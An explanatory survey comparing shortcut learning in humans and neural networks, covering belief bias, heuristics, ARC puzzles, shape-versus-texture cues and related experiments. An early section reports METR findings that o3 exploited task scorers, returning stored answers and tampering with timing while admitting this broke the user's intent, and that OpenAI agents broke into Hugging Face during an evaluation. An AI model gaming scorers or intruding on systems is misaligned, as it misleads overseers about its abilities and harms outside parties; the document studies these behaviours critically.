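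Benny shows that a learner can make progress under a marking scheme while learning the wrong rules. He isn't a clean example of a shortcut, because his rules gave wrong answers even on ordinary questions and he got through by adjusting his answers to match the key. Asking a learner to explain his answers can reveal the problem, as it did when Benny told Erlwanger his rules.

### Pupils who game the tutor, agents that game the scorer

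Benny believed that he was doing mathematics, so he wasn't gaming a test. Some pupils do game the tutoring software they use at school, by clicking through the hints until the program displays the answer or trying one number after another until it accepts one. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, observed pupils and found that gaming took up only a small part of their time but was more closely associated with poor learning than chatting or idling was. The team also trained a program to recognise gaming in the software's logs of pupils' actions. Some pupils who gamed the software still did well on the later test, so gaming alone did not prove that a pupil lacked the knowledge.

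AI agents do something similar. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, often gives them programming tasks that a computer scores. The main example in its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that returned the correct answer already stored by the scoring system and interfered with the timing. When METR asked whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted.

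A model's later answer is weak evidence of what it "knew" at the time because, as Strohmaier and colleagues point out, asking a language model how it solved a problem just makes it generate more text. METR had better evidence. OpenAI let it examine some of o3's chains of thought, the working that the model writes before it answers, and those that METR's detector had flagged contained reasoning about the exploit. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. When METR described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still exploited the scorer in 14 of 20 attempts.

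Unlike the program that paused Tetris, o3 could state the purpose of its task, but it may still have been following a habit. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its score on these tests, and suggests that it had learned to exploit scorers in training, where doing so was rewarded. If so, o3 was like a learner using a shortcut in that it carried a rule over from training to a setting where nobody wanted it, but it differed in being able to say that the rule was unwanted.

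The rate of exploits depended heavily on the test. METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but they were more than 43 times as common on another, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program there. Teachers would similarly expect pupils who can see the marking scheme to write their answers to fit it.

Grading such runs is itself a problem. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) calculated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if it counted every detected cheating attempt as a failure, and over 270 hours if it counted the attempts as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the long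 tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It had to let OpenAI review the text before publication, but says the review changed no conclusions.

A school would fail a pupil who cheated, because its rules are about fairness as well as knowledge. Failing a model for using an exploit is harder to justify when the aim is to measure what it can do, because it might have been able to solve the task without the exploit. Similarly, a pupil who clicked through the hints may or may not have known the answer.

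The consequences can also reach beyond the test. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

### Knowing what the exam was for

Comparing a model like the sentence classifier to a lazy student is misleading, because laziness implies that the student knew of a harder way and avoided it. A student can usually say what an exam was for, but the classifier had only sentences and labels, so it could neither state the purpose of the task nor misunderstand it. The comparison fits o3 better on this point than it fits any earlier system in this section.

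The comparison with students is weaker when it comes to what keeps a learner from cheating. A student who cheats knowingly risks a failed course and a bad reputation, and most students accept, at least grudgingly, that they are supposed to learn something. METR also had people do its tasks and paid them according to their scores, which gave them a motive to cheat. It knows of only one who exploited a task in the way the models did. A few people found simpler methods, such as starting their clock late, and METR acknowledges that they might have tried cleverer ones if those had been unavailable. Even so, someone who had predicted o3's behaviour from that of these paid professionals would have expected far fewer exploits than METR found.

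METR warns that if developers penalise a model in training only for the cheating they detect, they may teach it to cheat in ways they can't detect. Schools face the same problem with students. METR prefers to fix the scorer whenever someone finds a flaw in it, just as a sensible examiner replaces a leaked exam paper.

Where an engineer should look for a model's next failure depends on whether the last one came from an unknowing shortcut or from test-gaming. If the model has learned that "nobody" means contradiction, the engineer should look in the training data, and the model will make the mistake whether or not anyone is scoring it. If the model exploits scorers, the engineer should check what the scoring program would accept besides an honest solution. The second search is closer to a teacher's experience, but the flaws are in software, and a teacher would not understand many of them.

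## Human heuristics in reasoning experiments, repeated on language models

Psychologists have spent decades writing reasoning problems in which an easy cue points to the wrong answer. Researchers can give the same problems to people and language models and see whether both make the same mistakes. Most of the classroom studies could not make this comparison. The psychologists' results also give researchers a list of errors to expect from models.

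### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick (2012), in *Representativeness Revisited*, explain many of these errors by attribute substitution, in which a person who faces a hard question answers an easier one without noticing. For example, someone who has just been thinking about her love life may answer a question about her general happiness by reporting how happy she is with her love life. This happens when the attribute asked about is hard to judge, a related attribute comes to mind easily, and slower thinking doesn't correct the substitution. Nobody substitutes an easier question when asked for their birthday, because they can remember the answer.

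A well-known puzzle shows the same thing with numbers. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, which is $1.10 minus a dollar, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects the idea that heuristics are mainly a source of error. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) describe how a baseball player catches a high ball. He fixes his eyes on it and runs at whatever speed keeps the angle of his gaze constant. He ignores the wind, the spin and the distance, and still ends up where the ball comes down.

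Their main example is a rule called take-the-best, which guesses which of two cities is larger. The rule goes through the cues in order of validity, meaning how often a cue picks the right city when it distinguishes between the two. It stops at the first cue that distinguishes them, for instance that only one city has a major-league soccer team, and ignores the rest. Across 20 prediction problems of this kind, take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average and predicted new cases more accurately than multiple regression, which used 7.7 cues and calculated a weight for each. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. On the city problem, it also beat several more complex methods.

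Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this with a standard formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average prediction over many samples of data is from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but when it has few examples it also fits chance patterns in them, so its variance is high. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London. The more flexible the curve, the better it fitted the sample, but a moderately flexible curve best predicted the temperatures on days outside the sample. Take-the-best keeps variance low by ignoring how the cues are related.

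Ignoring those relations doesn't always improve predictions. In one artificial environment, a version of take-the-best that considered them predicted better. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore hold that a heuristic is good or bad only in relation to an environment, an idea they call ecological rationality.

Only some heuristics are shortcuts in the sense used here. The baseball player's rule is not one, because a gust of wind that moves the ball also changes the angle of his gaze, so he corrects for the wind without thinking. The soccer cue would mislead someone in a country where the large cities have no major-league teams. Even there, it would be a shortcut only if someone, such as a geography teacher, had wanted the person to learn a different rule. A person who just wants to guess right has no reason to avoid the cue.

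Take-the-best does well because it avoids overfitting when examples are scarce. That doesn't justify recognising cows by grass in a network trained on a huge collection of pictures, even though grass is a good cue on farms.

### Belief against logic

Suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the cheap ones can't be, although this conclusion sounds false. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes sounds true, but it doesn't follow, because expensive cigarettes might be the only addictive things.

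Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students arguments like these, mostly embedded in short passages about current affairs. The students had to assume the passage was true and decide whether a conclusion followed from it. The table gives the percentage who said it did.

| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
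|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid but unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid but believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid and unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the passage. Evans and colleagues wondered whether some students had misunderstood the task, so in the third experiment they stressed that "yes" meant the conclusion followed. Students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid but believable conclusions.

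Psychologists call this belief bias, and it resembles a shortcut. In everyday life, a sound argument usually has a believable conclusion, so believability is a useful cue. In the third experiment, which varied believability and validity separately, accuracy was about 92% when the two agreed and 43% when they conflicted. In Kahneman and Frederick's terms, many students seem to have substituted the question "Is it true?" for "Does it follow?" But the substitution was incomplete, because students accepted far more of the unbelievable conclusions when they were valid than when they were invalid.

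Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new problems of this kind and gave them to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. People and models both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. Problems that people often got wrong were also harder for the models, even among problems of the same type, and the models were less confident on problems that took people longer.

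An easier task produced less bias. People and models were asked to suppose that puddles are bigger than seas, and then to choose whether seas would be bigger or smaller than puddles. Both did well, and belief had no significant effect on their accuracy.

The third task was the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a 7 with a D on the back would break the rule. People tend to choose D and 3, the two cards named in the rule. They do much better when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

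Lampinen and colleagues found that realistic rules helped the models too, although the advantage was statistically clear for only three of the five. Most of their human participants did no better than chance even on the realistic rules. Those who did better were mainly the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem.

But people and models made different mistakes. People mostly picked the two cards mentioned in the rule. The models did this less often and were more likely to pick the card corresponding to F, which cannot break the rule whatever is on its back. Part of this difference depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers. A psychologist could have predicted that the models would find abstract rules harder, but would probably have been wrong about which cards they chose.

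Psychologists have often cited belief bias and results on the Wason task as evidence that people have two systems of reasoning, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and governed by rules. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a single network gave both biased and logical answers, depending on the task. The errors alone therefore don't prove that people have two systems.

Some human-like errors disappeared from newer models. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested language models on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat and ball problem, and on semantic illusions, such as asking how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (it was Noah). GPT-3 made errors strikingly like people's intuitive ones, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them. A related version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning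 Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), reached the same conclusion.

The newer models may have reasoned more carefully or, as with the captain problem, may have seen such puzzles explained in their training data. Either way, a list of human errors would have predicted GPT-3's mistakes on these tests fairly well, but its successors' poorly.

### Errors that people don't make

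McCoy and colleagues started from the task language models are trained on, predicting the next word, rather than from human psychology. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), they argue that a model's strengths and weaknesses depend on this task, the training text and the model's architecture. They predicted, for example, that a model would be less accurate when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even if the question has only one right answer and that answer doesn't depend on probability.

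They tested this with simple ciphers, among other tasks. In the cipher rot-13, each letter stands for the one thirteen places later in the alphabet. A person decoding with a table should get a bizarre sentence right about as reliably as an ordinary one, because the table works the same way for both. But the models were more accurate when the decoded sentence was probable. Someone marking the answers might blame the errors on a misunderstanding of the cipher, and would not think to check how probable the decoded sentences were.

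McCoy and colleagues see this as a weakness, but they also find it remarkable that a system trained to predict words can decode rot-13 at all. They tested models from 2023, and newer ones that write out their working may be less affected.

Letter-string analogies led to a longer dispute. If abc changes to abd, then ijk should change to ijl, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved such problems about as well as people. Hodel and West suspected that the model was partly repeating its training data, so in *Response* (2023) they tested GPT-3 and people with an invented alphabet and with steps of two letters instead of one.

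*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reports a larger comparison, which used alphabets with the letters in a different order and one made of symbols. People did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse. The models usually answered correctly when asked which letter came next in an altered alphabet, so they seemed to understand the new order but had trouble using it in an analogy.

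Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that their critics had misunderstood some of the original materials, and presented evidence that language models can solve the altered problems too. Even if they can, the comparison with people may still hold, because a model that can solve a problem under the right conditions may be less reliable than people after a change that people handle easily. That difference in reliability matters for predicting failures.

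### The right grid from a different rule

Earlier researchers had used models' errors to infer how they reasoned. Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute also examined correct answers, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles meant to be easy for people. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler variant of ARC, a well-known test of abstract reasoning, and each puzzle focuses on one of 16 concepts, such as inside versus outside.

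*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved only 25% of these abstract reasoning tasks. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that o3 solved 77% at the first attempt when it received the grids as text. People had solved 73% at the first attempt, working from pictures.

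Beger and colleagues also had each model state its rule in words. They sorted the rules by hand into those that expressed the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples. The table covers only puzzles where the final grid was right. The models had text input and could run code.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Rule that doesn't fit | Could not be classified |
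|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Leaving out the human rules that nobody could classify raises the share of intended rules to 91.1%. If all of those unclear rules had been unintended, people would have done no better than o3. That seems unlikely, since many people may just have typed something careless, but the size of the gap between people and o3 is uncertain.

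A person looking at pictures could hardly have used some of the unintended rules. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. These numbers were arbitrary labels the researchers used to write the grids as text. Beger and colleagues accept that people who received the same text might have used the numbers too, but nobody has tested this. The input format could therefore explain part of the gap.

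Other unintended rules did not involve the numbers. In one puzzle, the intended rule depended on which shape was at the bottom of an overlapping stack, but Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This worked on the examples and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, but it would have failed on a slightly different puzzle.

The clearest evidence of shortcuts is in the wrong grids. For 52.1% of its wrong grids, o3 had stated an unintended rule that fitted all the examples. The models could also identify the intended rule without being able to apply it. When o3 received pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

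In a further test, Beger and colleagues removed a cue from the original ARC puzzles by replacing the numbers that stand for colours with symbols such as "?" and "&". This change should not matter, but the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a newer model, fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The researchers suspect that the model had become too used to the numbers in training, though it may simply have trouble reading rows of punctuation.

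### What a stated rule can reveal

Evans and colleagues had already faced the problem of interpreting such explanations, because they asked most of their students to explain their answers or think aloud. In the second experiment, 24 of the 29 students who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. The students who looked at the premises may have reasoned from them, or each student may have chosen an answer first and then justified it. Evans and Wason had found in 1975 that people gave logical-sounding reasons for choices that a bias had apparently produced.

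A language model's explanation has the same weakness. Beger and colleagues found that, with text input, each model's grid matched its stated rule in 92% to 98% of the cases they could assess, but the model might have reached both in some other way. When the grid is right, a match is weak evidence that the model used the rule, because several rules may lead to the same answer, as with the stars and moons. A wrong grid that follows exactly from an odd rule is better evidence.

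A stated rule also describes only one attempt. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 test cases three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of the cases. The students were inconsistent too. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid but unbelievable conclusions, and accepting one barely predicted whether the student would accept the other.

A stated rule helps researchers predict failures mainly because it suggests a test. If Claude says that the bottom shape is the one that fills the least of its box, a researcher can draw a stack in which the bottom shape fills the most. If Claude then gives the wrong answer that its rule implies, the researcher has evidence for the rule beyond Claude's own explanation.

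*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) took a step in this direction with 1,600 new puzzles. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. Each new puzzle has ten test grids, which gives a rule that works by accident more chances to fail. Models have scored far higher on the ARC tests since Beger and colleagues' study, but on the new puzzles the best model tested got only 63% of the grids right and solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of these failures may be copying errors rather than signs of a wrong rule.

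Mondorf and colleagues examined the models' internal representations instead of asking the models for rules. The representations grouped puzzles mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring or moving them, and less by the concepts the designers had in mind. These groupings held across quite different puzzles, so the models had formed general ideas of some kind. But neither study checked the rules stated by the newer models, so it is unclear whether these models now give the intended rule as often as people do.

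### Copied from people or reached separately

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for belief bias in language models. Models may have learned it by imitating people's bad arguments for believable conclusions, which appear in the training text. Or people and models may have developed the same bias separately, because most of what people encounter and most of what they write is believable. Expecting believable things would then help a person draw conclusions quickly and help a model predict the next word.

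The cipher results give some support to the second explanation. There can't be much text in which people decode rot-13 wrongly because the message was odd, so the models probably didn't copy that error. Training to predict probable text would explain it, and could also produce belief bias, since a believable conclusion is usually a probable one. If so, the same tendency causes a humanlike error on syllogisms and an error on ciphers that seems strange to people. The Wason results also fit poorly with simple copying, because the models made fewer of the typical human errors. But these comparisons draw on separate experiments with different models, so the explanation remains an inference.

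Copying is a more plausible explanation for GPT-3's intuitive answers to famous puzzles, since people have written both the wrong and the right answers many times. It could also explain part of the similarity between humans and models on ConceptARC. A model that describes a puzzle in terms of objects and containers is using words it learned from people, and may or may not have divided up the grid as a person would.

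Lampinen and colleagues propose settling the question by changing the text that models learn from. For instance, researchers could train one model on text with the bad arguments removed and another on text full of unbelievable statements. If the first model showed no belief bias, the bias would come from copying people. If the first model still showed the bias and the second didn't, the bias would come from the kind of world the text describes.

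## Experiments that give people and networks the same cues to learn

When a language model makes a mistake that people also make, it may have copied the mistake from human-written text. Experiments with invented pictures avoid this problem because nobody has written about the pictures. The researchers also control how well each cue predicts the answer, so they can see which cue a person or a network learns to use.

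### Five shapes and a rival cue

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) had people and networks learn five categories of figures, each with its own overall shape. Each figure was made of 30 to 55 small coloured patches in five straight segments, and the arrangement of the segments determined the shape. The number, size and position of the patches varied between pictures so that no accidental detail revealed the category.

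The researchers then added a rival cue on purpose, a different one in each of four versions of the task:

- a single patch of a certain colour in a certain place
- the colour of one segment
- the average size of the patches
- the colour of the whole figure

Twenty-five people did each version. They saw a figure for one second, chose a category and then learned the right answer. They did 300 of these training trials, and after every 60 they did 40 test trials without feedback. The network was ResNet50, a convolutional network already trained to classify ordinary photographs. It then trained on 2,000 of the figures.

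In the simplest form of the task, both cues always gave the right answer in training, so a good score could not show which one a learner was using. The test therefore used four kinds of picture, and each way of solving the task produces a different pattern of scores across them. Some pictures kept both cues as they were in training. Conflict pictures combined the shape of one category with the rival cue of another, and the researchers counted the answer that matched the shape as correct. Others had only the shape, and the rest had only the rival cue, with the segments scattered.

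| What the learner relies on | Both cues | Conflict | Shape only | Rival cue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| Rival cue | high | low | low | high |
| Both | high | medium | high | high |
| Neither | low | low | low | low |

When both cues predicted the answer perfectly, people relied on shape in three of the four versions. Their average score was at least 70% on pictures with both cues, but only 20% to 24% on pictures with only the rival cue, where guessing gives 20%. The network relied more on the rival cue. It scored well on pictures with only that cue and at or below chance on pictures where the two cues conflicted, although it had usually learned something about shape too.

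Malhotra and colleagues then made shape less reliable than the rival cue by scattering the segments in a fifth of the training pictures. Shape indicated the correct answer in only 80% of trials, while the rival cue did so in all of them. People kept using shape in the same three versions and still scored only 18% to 24% on the rival cue. The network now relied almost entirely on the rival cue, and its score on shape alone fell close to chance in most versions.

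The colour of the whole figure was the only rival cue that people used. When shape and colour both predicted perfectly, 12 of the 25 people relied on shape and 13 on colour, and almost nobody used both. When shape was right only 80% of the time, 7 of 25 relied on it. People may therefore respond to how well a cue predicts if the rival cue is easy enough, but with groups this small, the drop from 12 to 7 could be due to chance.

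The researchers also calculated what an ideal learner with no preferences would do. This learner relies only on counts of the features it has seen. For example, it estimates the probability that a category 1 figure has shape A as (n + 1)/(N + 5), where N is the number of category 1 figures seen so far, n is how many of them had shape A, and 5 is the number of possible shapes. It does the same for every other feature, multiplies the probabilities and compares the categories. It would have learned both cues, which neither the people nor the network generally did.

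Judged by this task alone, people learned a worse rule than the networks did. Those who went by shape had to guess on a fifth of the training pictures, even though a cue that always worked was also visible. Nobody had told them which rule to learn, so their reliance on shape isn't quite a shortcut. It also makes sense outside the laboratory, since a chair is still a chair after someone paints it.

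### Taking the shape away

Malhotra and colleagues also tested whether people had missed the rival cues only because shape distracted them. They scattered the segments in every picture, which left a single cue to the category, and tested each cue on ten new people. The network learned all four cues. People scored 98.67% when the cue was the colour of the whole figure and 52.40% when it was the average patch size. They scored 21.47% with the colour of one segment and 17.47% with the place and colour of one patch, so they were guessing in both cases.

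The researchers then described the cue to another group, highlighted it in two examples, showed each figure for three seconds instead of one and offered a larger bonus. This group had to work out only which colour or place went with which category, but their scores with the segment and the patch were still no better than chance.

Poor eyesight doesn't explain this. In a pilot study, people looked at a highlighted patch in one picture and then clicked on the same position in another. Their clicks were typically off by a quarter of a patch's width. So people could see these cues, unlike some image patterns that networks can use.

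Malhotra and colleagues think memory is the likely obstacle. To discover that every figure in a category has, say, a green segment, a person has to hold five colours in mind, compare them with the colours of earlier figures in that category, and rule out those that don't recur. Most people can't do that in one to three seconds. A network doesn't have this limit. Similar networks can even learn arbitrary labels for more than a million images of random static.

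These results support part of each view. People, like the network, mostly settled on one cue and ignored another that would have worked as well or better, as the similarity view predicts. But people's choice depended on their existing habits and on what they could keep in mind, while the network's depended on how predictive the cues were. Shape stands out most to a person looking at the figures, so predicting that the network would use the most noticeable cue would have been wrong.

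One objection is that people have spent their lives in a world where shape matters, so a network with the same history might behave the same way. The researchers tested a version of this by taking a ResNet50 trained on photographs with altered textures, which is meant to teach a network to rely on shape, and then training it on the figures. It used shape more than before, but it still favoured the rival cue once that cue predicted better, even when they froze all but the last of its 50 layers. This only partly answers the objection, because a human lifetime is a much richer education than a set of altered photographs.

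People also had less practice than the network. They saw 300 figures in most of the experiments, while the network went through its 2,000 repeatedly until it stopped improving. Malhotra and colleagues concede that with much more training some people might have switched to a better cue, such as patch size. But the network relied more on the rival cue from the start of its training, and no group of people showed any sign of switching. A more serious limit is that the three network designs tested, which all produced the same pattern, date from 2016 or earlier.

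### The dispute over texture

The altered photographs came out of an earlier debate about shape and texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects by texture, while people recognise them by shape. They had used software to combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, for instance an aeroplane covered in the texture of clocks. People tended to answer "aeroplane", while networks tended to answer "clock". Many researchers took this as a basic difference between human and machine vision.

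Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the experiment's design. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so more of the picture supported the texture answer. The texture also included colour and fragments of shape, such as pieces of a clock's outline. People answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

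Their own experiment weakens one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measures how much accuracy remains. They took 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories and made four altered versions of each. For the first, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the overall outline. The second used a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as a wheel or an ear. The other two smoothed away fine texture or removed the colour. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

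| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |

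The 6 × 6 shuffle is the most informative test because it leaves the texture within each piece intact. A network that relied mainly on texture should have kept much of its accuracy, but ResNet50 with basic training kept only 27.6%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied on local shape, meaning the form of small parts.

The comparison between shape and texture is less even than the table suggests. By the paper's measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. Smoothing probably did less damage partly because it removed less of its cue. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods only reduce a cue. The results are therefore good evidence that the older network needed local shape, but weaker evidence that it could do without texture.

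The results for newer networks matter more for the similarity view. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to people overall. It lost almost exactly as much as they did from the two shuffles, though somewhat more from the changes to texture and colour. A better training procedure raised ResNet50 from 27.6% to 61.8% with the same design, so much of the gap in the older results came from how the network was trained. Newer training doesn't always close the gap, since MobileNetV3 stayed at 21.7%. Some modern procedures also blank out random parts of the training pictures, and Burgert and colleagues note that this may have prepared the networks for shuffled pieces in particular.

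A network that loses about as much accuracy as people do may not keep using human cues when it learns something new. The ResNet50 with the altered photographs had also moved closer to people, but it switched to the rival cue when the figures made that worthwhile. Similarly, Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. An engineer who wants to guess a network's cue should therefore look at what distinguishes the categories in its training pictures before asking what a person would look at.

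### What learners pick up first

People and networks are more alike in the order in which they learn things. At first, both may give answers that don't depend on the question. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024), people learned which three plants belonged to each of eight planets. Some plants belonged to several planets and others to only one. Early in training, people tended to choose the common plants even for planets where those plants didn't belong. Networks learning the same associations went through a similar phase.

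A learner who cannot yet tell the planets apart does best by answering from the base rates, meaning how often each plant is correct overall. If the penalty is the squared error, the best constant answer is the average of all the correct answers:

ŷ = (1/N) × (y₁ + y₂ + … + y<sub>N</sub>)

Every example pushes the network towards this average, while the differences between examples push it in different directions, so the network learns the average fastest. Rubruck and colleagues proved this for simple linear networks that can add a constant whatever the input is. Linear networks without that constant skipped the averaging phase when the inputs had nothing in common, which shows that a network can learn the task without going through that phase. Ordinary pictures have enough in common to bring the phase back, even without the constant.

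The human evidence comes from ten people trained over three days and 46 more online, and the comparison with networks is qualitative. The evidence also doesn't explain why people do this. They may have been making sensible guesses while they knew nothing else.

Simple rules come after that phase. In *From simple to complex* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 87 people sorted cartoon bees into good and bad. The eight different bees varied in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, with two options for each. A rule about one feature, such as "short wings are good", was more accurate than guessing but failed for some bees. Both people and small networks trained from scratch learned to sort the bees that fitted such a rule sooner than the exceptions.

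The researchers measured a rule's complexity by its sensitivity, the number of the three features that would change the answer if altered alone. For "short wings are good", the sensitivity is 1 for every bee, because only the wings matter. For a rule that calls a bee good when it has an odd number of three particular traits, the sensitivity is 3, because changing any one feature flips the answer. Sensitivity rose during training in both people and networks.

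After training, people also judged bees with one feature hidden. Among 20 people who had mastered a task in which any of the three features offered a simple rule, those who had relied on a feature while learning relied on it again in this test. The sample is small, and falling back on a simple rule is reasonable when part of the bee is hidden. But if the result holds up, a learner with a nearly perfect score can still have an old shortcut that shows only when conditions change.

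### Memorising or finding the rule

Those experiments used simple or older kinds of network. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, compared people with two-layer transformers, small versions of the design behind today's language models. In most of the experiments, a person saw a ring of seven pictures and seven digits with another picture in the middle. One picture in the ring matched the middle one, and the right answer was always the digit three steps clockwise from that matching picture. A learner could discover this rule or just memorise which digit went with which picture.

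The researchers distinguished use of the rule from memory by testing people on new pictures, where only the rule helps, and on familiar pictures with no match in the ring, where only memory helps. They also varied how repetitive the training was. One group saw all the training pictures equally often, while another saw a single picture in about 92% of the trials.

| Training | New pictures (needs the rule) | Familiar pictures, no match (needs memory) |
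|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally often | 85.7% | 7.26% |
| One picture in most trials | 17.0% | 97.4% |

These scores are for people, and chance is 10%. All groups were about equally accurate in training, so training accuracy did not reveal the difference. The transformers showed the same split, scoring near 100% on one test and near chance on the other. People and transformers switched at about the same degree of repetition.

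If the aim was to teach the rule, memorising was a shortcut, and people and transformers both memorised under the same conditions. This is some of the best evidence for the similarity view, because both learners had the same kind of task and the researchers repeated the main human experiment with a new sample. It also shows that people respond to the statistics of what they learn from. People in *Feature blindness* may have ignored better cues because most of those cues were too hard for them to use, whereas memorising a few digits and counting three steps are both easy.

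People and transformers responded similarly to the content of the training examples but differently to their order. People who saw varied pictures first and repetitive ones later did better at the rule than people who had the reverse order, and they remembered the digits just as well. The transformers gained nothing from either order, and in the second half of training they lost whatever they had learned in the first.

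### Predictivity, availability and blocking

How much a network relies on a cue depends on both how well the cue predicts the right answer and how easily the network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A cue that gives the right answer nine times out of ten has a predictivity of 0.9.

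They built artificial data with two cues and varied these properties separately. The better cue had a predictivity of 0.9. The other had a lower predictivity, but they made it more available by multiplying its signal. They then compared how much a network relied on the more available cue with how much an ideal classifier would:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier

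When the difference in availability was large enough, networks relied more on the less predictive cue. For example, they were biased towards a cue with a predictivity of 0.85 when its signal was 64 times as strong as the other cue's. Adding layers increased the bias, and linear networks showed little of it.

Hermann and colleagues worked out how a cue's signal strength and reliability trade off in very wide networks with one hidden layer. Under some simplifying approximations, a nonlinear network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger a × μ, where a is the strength of the cue's signal and μ measures how far the cue separates the two categories. The value of μ is about 1.28 for a predictivity of 0.9 and 1.04 for 0.85, so the network would be more sensitive to the less reliable cue once that cue's signal was about 1.24 times as strong as the other's.

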